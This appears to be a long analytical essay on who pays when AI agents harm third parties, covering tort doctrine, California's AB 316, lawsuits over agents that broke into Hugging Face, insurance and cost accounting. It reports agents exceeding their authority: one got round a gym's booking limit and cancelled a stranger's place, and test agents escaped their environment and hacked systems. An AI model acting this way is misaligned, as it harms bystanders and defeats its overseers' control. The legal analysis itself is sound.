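American product liability law lets an injured person recover from a commercial seller of a defective product without proving that the seller was careless. The injured person does not have to be the buyer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft fell out and the car hit another vehicle. The California Supreme Court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue. It reasoned that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a reputable maker.

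That reasoning suits AI agents well. Bird could read reviews of OpenClaw and decide how much access to give it, but the stranger on the waitlist had no such choice.

A defect is hard to show when the agent did what its user wanted. Under one common test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A user who is pleased with the result has no complaint, and a bystander may have no particular expectations of software they have never heard of. The other main test compares a design's risks with its benefits and considers whether a better design was available. This test suits these cases better because it counts dangers to bystanders. An agent that can cancel other people's reservations without asking anyone might be defective if a confirmation step would have added little burden. But the court is then weighing much the same things as in Hand's formula, and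 the victim needs an expert to explain what else the developer could have done.

American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. A federal judge in Florida allowed some product liability claims over a chatbot app to go ahead in 2025, but older cases often treated software as a service or as information. Courts are also reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss in product liability cases, as they are in negligence cases.

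### The ship and the dock

The Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910) concerns a man who damaged someone else's property by doing his job properly. On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By ten that night the cargo was off, but the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, sometimes with thicker ones. The waves threw the ship against the dock all night, causing $500 in damage to the dock.

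The court agreed that staying at the dock was good seamanship and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. It still held the shipowner liable because the crew had deliberately kept the ship where it would damage the dock, and had "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". The court compared the owner to a starving man who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can.

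In Gooen's terms, the captain was a faithful agent. He did his job and did not act in his own interest, and his employer would have had good reason to fire him if he had cast off. Suppose that drifting ashore would have cost the ship's owner $20,000. A captain applying Hand's formula would stay, because preventing $500 in damage to the dock does not justify losing $20,000. Under a negligence rule, the dock's owner would therefore bear the $500. The court also allowed the captain to stay, but it made the ship's owner, who benefited from that choice, pay for the damage.

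*Vincent* is the clearest precedent for charging a principal for justified harm, but its scope is narrow. The Supreme Court of Minnesota said that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had snapped without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. The owner was liable because the captain had deliberately used someone else's property. An agent that knowingly uses a stranger's resources to save its principal's looks similar, but Bob's collision with a cyclist does not. The captain was also a person, whose deliberate choice the court could treat as the owner's. A court would have to decide whether a program's choice counts in the same way.

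Two of the five judges disagreed. Judge Lewis thought the damage was an inevitable accident and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. His argument is stronger for counterparties than for bystanders. A supplier who deals with purchasing agents can raise prices to cover occasional losses, but someone whose records turn up in another company's security test had no chance to charge for that risk.

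Other forms of strict liability apply to activities such as blasting, where a serious risk of physical harm remains even with reasonable care. A booking agent falls well outside that category. A test of hacking agents with reduced safeguards is closer, although most of its foreseeable harm is to data and money.

Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when an activity is expanding quickly. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a negligence rule affects how carefully people act but does less to limit how often they act. Under that rule, someone who runs 1,000 agents with reasonable care pays for none of the harm the agents still cause, and so has no reason to consider running only 500.

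### The rules applied to the waitlist

Suppose the gym and everyone involved had been in California. The stranger lost their place at the front of the waitlist, which was worth about $15 under the earlier assumptions.

Vicarious liability doesn't apply, because OpenClaw can't commit a tort. A human assistant who cancelled the reservation to move Bird up would have been serving Bird's purposes, so a court could have held Bird liable as an employer if the cancellation was a tort. The Australian position is probably narrower, since the High Court decided in 2024, in the unrelated case *Bird v DP*, that vicarious liability applies only to employers. Strict liability for dangerous activities doesn't apply either, because nobody was at risk of physical harm. *Vincent* is a loose analogy at best, because Bird faced no emergency and the stranger's place in a queue may not be property.

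This leaves negligence and product liability.

| Party | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, the user | Arguable once he knew that the agent had got round the gym's booking limit | None, because he sold nothing |
| OpenClaw, the agent software | Arguable if it should have asked before an irreversible step | Doubtful for a free, open-source program |
| Anthropic, the model developer | Arguable if better training or testing would have prevented the removal | Possible if a model counts as a product and this one was defective |
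| The booking company | The strongest claim, because its software let one customer cancel another's place | Possible, for the same flaw |

The early bookings matter mainly because they affect Bird's liability. When the agent told him it had found a way past the limit, he learned that it would use flaws in the gym's software. A careful user might then have told it to do only what an ordinary member could. If the removal came later, the stranger could argue that Bird had been warned.

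OpenClaw and Anthropic could each blame the other, or Bird. A court would want to know whether the harmful step came from the model's judgement, the permissions OpenClaw gave it, or something Bird typed. Any disclaimer of liability in the software's licence may bind Bird, but the stranger never agreed to it.

The booking company could have taken the cheapest precaution, which was for its software to check that the person cancelling a reservation had made it. Omitting that check is hard to defend under Hand's formula. The company could reply that Bird's agent exploited the flaw and should bear most of the blame. But if the stranger won against the booking company alone, the cost would fall on a business that had no part in the delegation and gained nothing from it.

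In practice, the stranger would probably lose against all four, because a missed pilates class is a purely financial loss at most. The early bookings give even weaker grounds for a tort claim. A human member who booked ahead of the limit might break the gym's terms, and the gym could cancel the bookings or the membership, but the other 19 members who wanted the place would have no claim.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

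Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the gym example, the section would cover Bird, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic and any company that had customised the model. If the stranger sued, none of them could argue in defence that the agent had acted autonomously.

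The section doesn't create a new right to sue, so the stranger would still have to prove each element of an existing claim, such as negligence. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Bird could no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but he could argue that he had no reason to expect what it did. Those two arguments use much of the same evidence, so the section may change the wording of some defences more than the outcomes of cases.

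Its main value is to stop a user and a developer from both blaming the software. They can still blame each other, and a court can then divide responsibility between people who have money. It doesn't help a victim who can't show that anybody was careless, so the gap Weil describes remains.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Two lawsuits are testing how far existing law makes OpenAI responsible for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face did not file either one.

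Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this and either knew about it or deliberately avoided knowing. LASST also alleges that OpenAI broke California's data access and fraud laws by, among other things, disabling the agents' cyber guardrails and giving them tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

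The allegation about employees matters because, if LASST proves it, the court can find that people did wrong without having to decide whether software can act knowingly.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue under this law, and LASST says it meets that requirement because it diverted work and resources to respond to the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to insist on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". It wants an injunction against unauthorised access and practices that threaten serious public harm. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

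California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same competition law and on the state's public nuisance statute. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. Other alleged targets include code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

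Bonta's lawyers seem to have written the complaint to show that the attack was foreseeable. They dismiss rogue AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they allege, OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense, so a central dispute is likely to be whether it should have foreseen the attack. The 80 incidents would be strong evidence if many happened before July, but the opening pages of the complaint don't give their dates.

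The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, says that CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment but gives no reply from the company. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged publicly that its agents carried out the attack, but said it had tried to keep them off the internet. According to the complaint, OpenAI also says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This helps OpenAI rebut a claim that it knew what its agents were doing, but supports a claim that it failed to monitor them.

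Neither suit would do much for the people who had to replace their access tokens. Private plaintiffs can't recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and civil penalties go to public funds. The state does object in its complaint that businesses and individuals shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. An injunction could reduce that cost in future, but it wouldn't reimburse anyone for past costs.

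### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, and need not have bought or used the product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so an agent can be defective even if its user is satisfied with it. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help someone harmed by an agent whose workings only its developer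 understands.

The directive is much more restrictive about which losses it covers. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for any professional purpose. Only individuals can claim. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, although people may be able to claim for them under other laws.

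Most of the harms in the earlier sections therefore fall outside it. A cyclist injured because a delivery robot's software was defective would be covered, but a gym member who lost a place in a queue would not. Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company. Its users could claim if a defective agent destroyed their personal files, but not if it only read them.

The directive also places liability on manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, not on the user who delegated the task. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product takes on the liability. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, including some against users, but abandoned it in 2025. National law will therefore continue to govern most claims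 against principals.

### Who should pay in the United States

In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome. Under this proposal, states could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, but couldn't regulate AI development or penalise developers for someone else's unlawful conduct involving their models.

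By October, after the Hugging Face attack, the administration was relying on liability as its main alternative to regulation. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent had told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is making creators "liable for what they build and generate". The White House's new Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but that warning gives victims no right to compensation.

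These positions are compatible only if existing law makes creators liable. Most American tort law is state law, so an overly broad federal override could eliminate the lawsuits the administration is relying on. The March wording, which protects developers from liability for other people's unlawful conduct, makes sense when a criminal misuses a model. It is harder to apply when an agent oversteps and its user has done nothing unlawful, because there may be no one else to blame.

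Two federal proposals differ over whether developers who take reasonable care should still be liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This is essentially a negligence standard, with a clearer duty for one kind of harm. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so a victim wouldn't need to find out what went wrong inside the company.

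A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, S 358, would make developers of the models it covers strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the AI, if the model's conduct would have been a tort or a crime had a human done it. The developer wouldn't be liable if the user, or a business that had adapted the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The victim would then seek compensation from the user or the business under ordinary law.

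This is O'Keefe's Fictive Approach in the form of a statute, and it does a fairly good job of filling the gap Weil describes. If a careful user's agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the developer pays in place of the missing human wrongdoer. If the user wanted the break-in, the user remains responsible. The statute still wouldn't help anyone harmed by conduct that is lawful for humans, such as the tenants and shoppers who pay more because pricing software has learned not to compete.

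Developers object to strict liability partly because they can't supervise every use of a general-purpose model. This objection is strongest for openly available models, which anyone can modify and run without the developer's knowledge. Small companies might also struggle to insure themselves against harms that nobody can estimate yet. Unlike a bystander, though, a developer can test a model across millions of tasks and spread the cost of rare accidents over all its customers.

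Making the developer pay also has a weakness when agents are faithful to their users. The developer will recover the cost through its prices, and unless it can tell which customers create more risk, a user who asks for results by any means will pay the same as one who tells the agent to leave other people's bookings alone. Rhode Island's exception for harm that the user could have anticipated partly addresses this problem, but only if the victim can find the user and prove what the user knew.

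## How much of the harm returns to the principal as expected liability

If principals had to pay for all the harm their agents did to other people, the gap in Gooen's accounts would close without a new category. Alice would expect to pay the cyclist's full $50, so her balance sheet would include it, and she would hire the safer courier. Viscusi makes the same point about manufacturers in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* When damages equal the harm, a firm bears the cost of selling an unsafe product and has a reason to sell a safer one.

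In practice, a principal pays only for harm that somebody notices, traces to the principal, claims compensation for and proves. Expected liability is the amount the principal can expect to pay once harm that fails any of these steps is excluded.

### From $1,000 of harm to $75 of liability

Suppose a company's agent causes other people $1,000 of expected harm a year. The rates in the table are invented, and each applies to what is left from the row above.

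| Stage | Share that gets through | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Agent causes harm | | $1,000 |
| Someone detects it | 50% | $500 |
| Someone traces it to the company | 60% | $300 |
| Victims claim | 50% | $150 |
| Victims win | 50% | $75 |

The company could halve the harm by spending $200 a year to have a person approve the agent's irreversible actions. This would save other people $500, so the company would be negligent under Hand's formula not to do it. But it would save the company only $37.50, half of its $75 expected liability, so a company that considers only its own money will decline.

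The $200 precaution pays for itself only if at least 40% of the $500 in harm returns to the company. Perfecting any one stage would raise the return from 7.5% to at most 15%, and perfecting any two would raise it to at most 30%. A reform that made every agent traceable, for example, would help some victims a lot but wouldn't change this company's decision.

The company can also save $37.50 by halving the chance that anyone traces the harm, perhaps by deleting its agent's records sooner. This might cost almost nothing, and it benefits only the company.

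Too few cases against agents' users and developers have reached judgment for anyone to estimate the real rates. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

### Losses that nobody notices or claims

A copied record or a lost place in a queue is much easier to miss than a broken leg. The stranger on the gym waitlist apparently never learned what had happened, and the three organisations that Claude models broke into during testing heard about it from Anthropic.

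Many of the losses people do notice are too small to be worth claiming. Filing a small claim in California normally costs at least $30, which the claimant can recover by winning. The stranger lost about $15. With an even chance of winning, the stranger would lose $7.50 on average by suing (0.5 × $15 − 0.5 × $30), before counting the time it takes.

Class actions help by combining many small claims, as they did for RealPage's tenants. Companies' terms of service often make users give up the right to join a class action, but bystanders never agreed to those terms. A class action still requires a lawyer to discover the harm and a court to find the claims similar enough to hear together. If 1,000 agents each cancel a different stranger's booking at a different business, the strangers' claims may have too little in common.

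### Actions that pass through several companies

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out that responsibility for an agent may be split among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user. The victim may not know who any of them are. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in only because OpenAI investigated its own test and came forward. A smaller operator might not have investigated, or might not have disclosed what it found.

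Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to know what went on inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. This inference helps a victim who can identify the car, but it is less useful to a website that has received a million requests through strangers' home internet connections, which hide who sent them.

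Even when a victim identifies everyone involved, splitting the liability weakens each party's incentive to prevent the harm. If four companies split the $75 equally, each expects to pay $18.75, and a company that buys the $200 precaution alone saves about $9. If all four shared its cost, they would still save only $37.50 in total.

### Losses that courts seldom compensate

Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. This lowers the success rate of claims and also their number, because lawyers turn down cases they expect to lose. An average like 7.5% can therefore hide large differences between kinds of harm.

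Suppose the $1,000 consists of $100 in physical injuries and $900 in financial losses. Injuries are easy to notice and courts readily compensate them, so the company can expect to pay $60 for the injuries but only $15 for the financial losses. The total is still $75, but the company has a fairly strong reason to prevent injuries and almost no reason to prevent financial losses. Most of the harm from booking, scraping and pricing agents is financial.

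### Principals who cannot pay

A victim who wins in court may still go unpaid. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

Suppose this person runs an agent that has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and could spend $500 to reduce that chance to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces potential victims' expected losses by $1,000. The table shows what each choice costs the principal.

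| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the precaution | $500 + 1% of $30,000 = $800 | $500 |
| Skips the precaution | 2% of $30,000 = $600 | 2% of $30,000 = $600 |

Under strict liability, the principal saves $200 by skipping the precaution, but under negligence, taking it is cheaper because a careful principal owes nothing. Shavell proved a general version of this result, which is a point in favour of negligence when defendants are poor. But a principal with less than $25,000 would skip the precaution under either rule.

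Limited assets also encourage people to take up risky activities. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Fairly few companies have ever been able to do that, but AI agents probably make the problem more common, because someone with modest savings can now run software that reaches thousands of other people's systems. A wealthy company may also be able to limit its liability by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

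### Contracts that move the cost

Kim argues in *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* that terms of service will probably be the most common way of regulating AI in the near future, and that companies use them to shift liability onto users, for example by having users promise to reimburse the company for claims that third parties bring. A third party isn't bound by that promise and can still sue the company, which can then try to recover the money from the user.

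The clause may not put the cost where a risk account needs it, even though the user is usually the principal. Many users won't have read it, and most couldn't make the model safer if they had. The developer often could, but the clause gives it less reason to. If the user has no money, the clause is worthless and the developer pays anyway. Kim would let companies set rules for how people use their products but make the companies strictly liable for harm to third parties.

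Some contracts instead move the cost from the customer to the supplier. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that suppliers of generative AI, including Microsoft, already promise to cover certain claims against their customers. These customers have less reason to worry about the harm that leads to those claims.

### Multiplying damages

Courts could make up for the missing $925 by awarding higher damages in the cases that succeed. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily add extra damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it. In the example, courts would multiply damages by 1/0.075, or about 13.3. The company's expected liability then rises to $1,000, and it takes the $200 precaution because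 doing so saves it $500.

Choosing the multiplier takes more than arithmetic, because it depends on why claims fail. Half of the claims in the example do. If they fail because victims can't obtain evidence, the company is escaping liability and the multiplier should make up for it. If they fail because the company did nothing wrong, the multiplier should not count them as escaped liability, and it should be 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

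Using one multiplier for every kind of harm would also misdirect the company's efforts. If the harm consists of $100 of injuries and $900 of financial losses, multiplying liability by 13.3 makes the company pay an expected $800 for the injuries and $200 for the financial losses. The total matches the harm, but the company has far too much reason to prevent injuries and still too little to prevent financial losses.

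*Deterrence and Damages* also points out that when defendants behave better, they usually become less likely to have to pay. Suppose the precaution halves the harm to $500 and lowers the chance of paying from 7.5% to 5%. If the court uses the average multiplier of 13.3 for everyone, the company's expected liability falls from $1,000 to about $333. The company saves $667 by preventing $500 of harm, so it would pay $600 for a precaution worth only $500. A court could avoid this by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant, but the careful company's multiplier would then be 20, and the court would have to explain why careful defendants pay a higher multiple than careless ones.

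American law doesn't work this way. Polinsky and Shavell note that it emphasises how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. California generally requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud before a jury can award punitive damages. A user whose agent quietly took more than it should have would rarely be liable for them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example would have to be 12.3 times the compensation, although the court left some room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect.

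The multiplier also wouldn't increase what a principal with $30,000 pays, because that principal already can't cover the original $100,000. It would make concealment more rewarding, since at a fixed multiplier of 13.3, halving the chance of being traced is worth $500 to the company instead of $37.50. Compensation would be very uneven, with a few victims receiving 13 times their loss and the rest getting nothing.

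Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, suggests using lawsuits as fully as possible and taxing the activity to cover the harm they miss. In the example, the tax would be $925 a year. The tax avoids very large damage awards and works even if no one traces a particular harm. But a tax can't reflect everything that affects how much harm someone is likely to do. If every company with a similar agent pays $925, a company that spends $200 on a precaution gets no reduction. The tax would discourage some companies from running such agents but wouldn't make the rest more careful.

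### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance can pay for harm when the principal can't afford to. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have mostly not charged for it, so a business with silent cover may pay the same premium whether it runs one agent or 1,000. The paper's lead author works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in the market growing, but the contributors also include people from other insurers, AI companies and universities.

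Insurers have begun to remove coverage for harm arising from generative AI. ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered three exclusions for generative AI since January 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In July, one of the people who wrote the exclusions didn't know how many insurers were using them.

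*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by late August and that no admitted product replaced the missing cover. Admitted products come from state-licensed insurers, and if one of these insurers fails, a state fund usually pays at least part of its customers' claims. General liability insurance normally pays when a business injures a passer-by. If a delivery company's policy has the broad exclusion and a robot directed by a language model hits a cyclist, the cyclist may be able to recover only from the company's own assets.

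Some insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell AI-specific policies that cover risks such as underperforming models, false outputs and intellectual property infringement (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). Cyber insurers are also reviewing their wording, partly because it isn't clear whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker.

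In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a non-admitted policy for small American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that it covers the business's own losses and third-party claims, including claims for bodily injury or property damage linked to an agent's autonomous actions.

The Cowbell policy applies to an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, exposing data without authorisation, producing inaccurate or unsafe output, or escaping established controls. Most of these are ways for an agent to fail its owner. By Bird's account, his agent exceeded its scope when it removed the stranger from the waitlist, but it arguably did none of these things when it booked classes early. An insurer that defines an incident this way is likely to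 leave out much the same harm as Gooen's categories do.

Deliberate harm is harder still to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. It uses insurers' public statements, which don't show what an insurer would actually pay. Its conditions for a risk to be insurable include that losses occur by chance and that nobody causes them intentionally. Losses fail both conditions when a principal tells an agent to cancel a rival's bookings. Excluding such losses is sensible, since otherwise people could buy insurance and then do the damage, but it leaves the victim dependent on the principal's own money.

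### How insurance affects care

An insurer bases its premium on what it expects to pay out. In the $1,000 example, the premium is $75 plus the insurer's costs and profit, and the insurer could sensibly reduce it by at most $37.50 if the principal takes the $200 precaution. So insurance can ensure that a victim who wins a claim gets paid, but it gives the principal no reason to prevent harm that would never lead to a successful claim.

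Within that limit, insurance's effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell found that if an insurer can see how careful a customer is and price accordingly, the customer takes the right amount of care. If it can't, the customer has less reason to be careful than without insurance, which is why Diana audited Alice and made her keep part of every loss. The people most likely to leave victims unpaid may not buy insurance at all, because much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves. For someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability, that share is 70%.

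Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they generally do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. The requirement may also keep people with few assets out of useful activities.

In principle, AI agents are easier to observe than drivers because they can record everything they do. Bacudo reports that Cowbell rates customers on how they monitor their agents, how much authority the agents have and what controls apply. Trout and colleagues recommend basing prices partly on tests of how agents perform, because agents change too fast for past claims to be a good guide. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* also proposes basing prices on agents' observed behaviour. Pricing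 this way should reduce the number of agents that exceed their instructions. It would reward avoiding harm to third parties only if insurers tested for that harm, and they have little reason to, because they rarely pay for it.

Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once, because insurance works best when losses are independent. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. For the largest risks, they suggest alternatives such as government support or a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers it would cover. A government guarantee would make it much more likely that victims get paid, but if developers don't pay for it, the cost moves from victims to taxpayers, who are also outsiders.

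### Compensation funds

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits with two other policies. One gives companies immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Immunity would reduce the $75 to zero for the harm it covers, so it makes sense only if the audits prevent more harm than the threat of being sued. The other policy is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.

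The United States has run a fund like this for vaccine injuries since 1988. A tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against, and patients don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

A similar fund for AI agents could pay victims who proved that an agent had caused their loss, even if they couldn't identify its principal. Suppose victims still detect only half of the $1,000 of harm, but a simple form leads them to claim 80% of what they detect, and the fund accepts 90% of claims. They would receive $360 instead of $75. However, because the fund would pay for losses from unidentified agents, it would also attract false claims.

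The effect on principals would depend on who finances the fund. A flat charge for each agent has the same weakness as the tax, because a careful principal pays as much as a careless one. The fund could recover money from principals it identified, but it would then have to trace them itself. All five incidents that Haykel describes involve a company's users or customers, who generally know which company they were dealing with. Bystanders often don't know which company was involved, so they would probably gain most from a fund that didn't require them to find out.

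### When liability is too high

Expected liability can also exceed the harm. Suppose an agent is worth $1,500 to its principal and causes others $1,000 of harm, for a net benefit of $500. If courts err in victims' favour or set the damages multiplier too high, the principal might expect to pay $2,000, so it would stop running the agent and the $500 would be lost. If expected liability were instead only $75, a principal would run an agent that is worth just $300 to it and does the same $1,000 of harm, for a net loss of $700.

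Correctly measured liability can deter useful work too, because principals who pay for all the harm they cause still don't collect all the benefits. In the earlier security example, fixing a flaw was worth $50,000 to a program's users, and opening records to prove the flaw existed cost other people $5,000. A tester who earns $4,000 for the job and has to pay that $5,000 will turn it down, and everyone else loses a net benefit of $45,000. The tester would take the job only with a higher fee or a contribution from the people who benefit.

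Damages for transfers can have a similar effect. A buyer who had to reimburse sellers for every discount or lost sale would have no reason to bargain or look for a cheaper seller. Some of the harm that never returns to principals as liability is therefore harm they shouldn't have to pay for, and reform shouldn't aim to return all of it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while standards for reasonable AI safety are still developing. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. For the small, scattered losses that faithful agents cause, too little liability seems much more likely than too much, because few of those losses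 reach a court.

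## Ways to enter third-party losses in the risk account

Principals bear liability for so little of the harm their agents cause third parties that most of it will appear in a risk account only if someone adopts a rule for entering it. Different rules can lead to different conclusions about whether the principal should run the agent at all.

### Five rules for one agent

Take an agent that is worth $400 a year to its principal. Its mistakes cost the principal an expected $30, and its work costs outsiders an expected $1,000. As in the earlier example, the principal can expect to pay $75 of that $1,000 in compensation.

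| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the principal's direct losses | $400 − $30 | +$370 |
| Add expected liability | $400 − $30 − $75 | +$295 |
| Count everyone's losses | $400 − $30 − $1,000 | −$630 |
| Keep separate accounts | Principal: $400 − $30 − $75; outsiders: $75 − $1,000 | +$295 and −$925 |
| Cap outsiders' losses at $200 | $1,000 is more than $200 | Forbidden |

In practice, Gooen comes close to counting only direct losses. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Reference* has a checklist of eight harm modes, four accidents and four defections, and none is about harm to outsiders. It defines collusion as coordination against the principal, so a cartel that raises prices for the principal's benefit would not be on the list.

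A prudent company already adds expected liability to its risk account, perhaps as an insurance premium, but this rarely changes the decision. The agent in the example would look worth running until expected liability reached $370, or 37% of the harm.

Zhang and Xu count everyone's losses in their model of delegated account use. They subtract the cost to platforms and third parties, K, from the value that the user, provider and platform create together, V:

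V_G = V − K

K falls as the provider invests more in the agent, though each further dollar reduces it by less.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a loss for each party the action reaches, then adds these losses together. Each loss is the product of the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and propagation, which is how far an error spreads before someone stops it. In the paper's example, an agent that misreads a vendor's page places 40 bad orders before anyone looks, whereas a clerk would have placed one.

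The propagation term is useful for software, but a formula that starts with the probability of failure misses harm by faithful agents. An agent that requests 100 pages because that serves its user hasn't failed, so the formula would count the website's loss as zero. The first term needs to be the probability of the harmful action, whether or not the agent failed.

Separate accounts add up to the same −$630 but also show who gains and who loses. The total alone could also describe an agent that cost its own principal $630 and harmed nobody else, and that principal would stop running it without outside pressure.

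A cap on third-party losses applies regardless of how much the agent is worth. It works like Gooen's risk budget, but limits other people's losses instead of what principals risk on their own account. It can be stricter or looser than adding up everyone's gains and losses. If the agent were worth $5,000, the total would be +$3,970, but the cap would still forbid using it. If the agent were worth $100 and cost outsiders $150, the cap would allow it, although the total would be −$80.

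### Counting the $75 once

The total of −$630 already includes the full $1,000 of harm, so the $75 in compensation does not change it. The payment transfers $75 from the principal to the victims, who then bear $925 of the harm. Subtracting the $75 again as a cost to the principal would give −$705 and count that part of the harm twice.

The cost of arranging the payment, however, lowers the total because nobody gains that money. If the two sides expect to spend $40 on lawyers and paperwork, the total falls to −$670.

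*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the objection that taxing AI for its environmental costs may be double counting. The objection would be right if the electricity already carried a tax equal to the damage. Similarly, if a user pays a website 4 cents for a scraping request that costs 4 cents to serve, the payment covers the site's loss, and the outsiders' account should show zero for that request.

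### What each rule recommends

The earlier $200 precaution, having a person approve the agent's irreversible actions, would halve both the harm to outsiders and the expected liability.

| Rule | Without approval | With approval | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's direct losses | +$370 | +$170 | Run it without approval |
| With expected liability | +$295 | +$132.50 | Run it without approval |
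| Everyone's losses | −$630 | −$330 | Don't run it |
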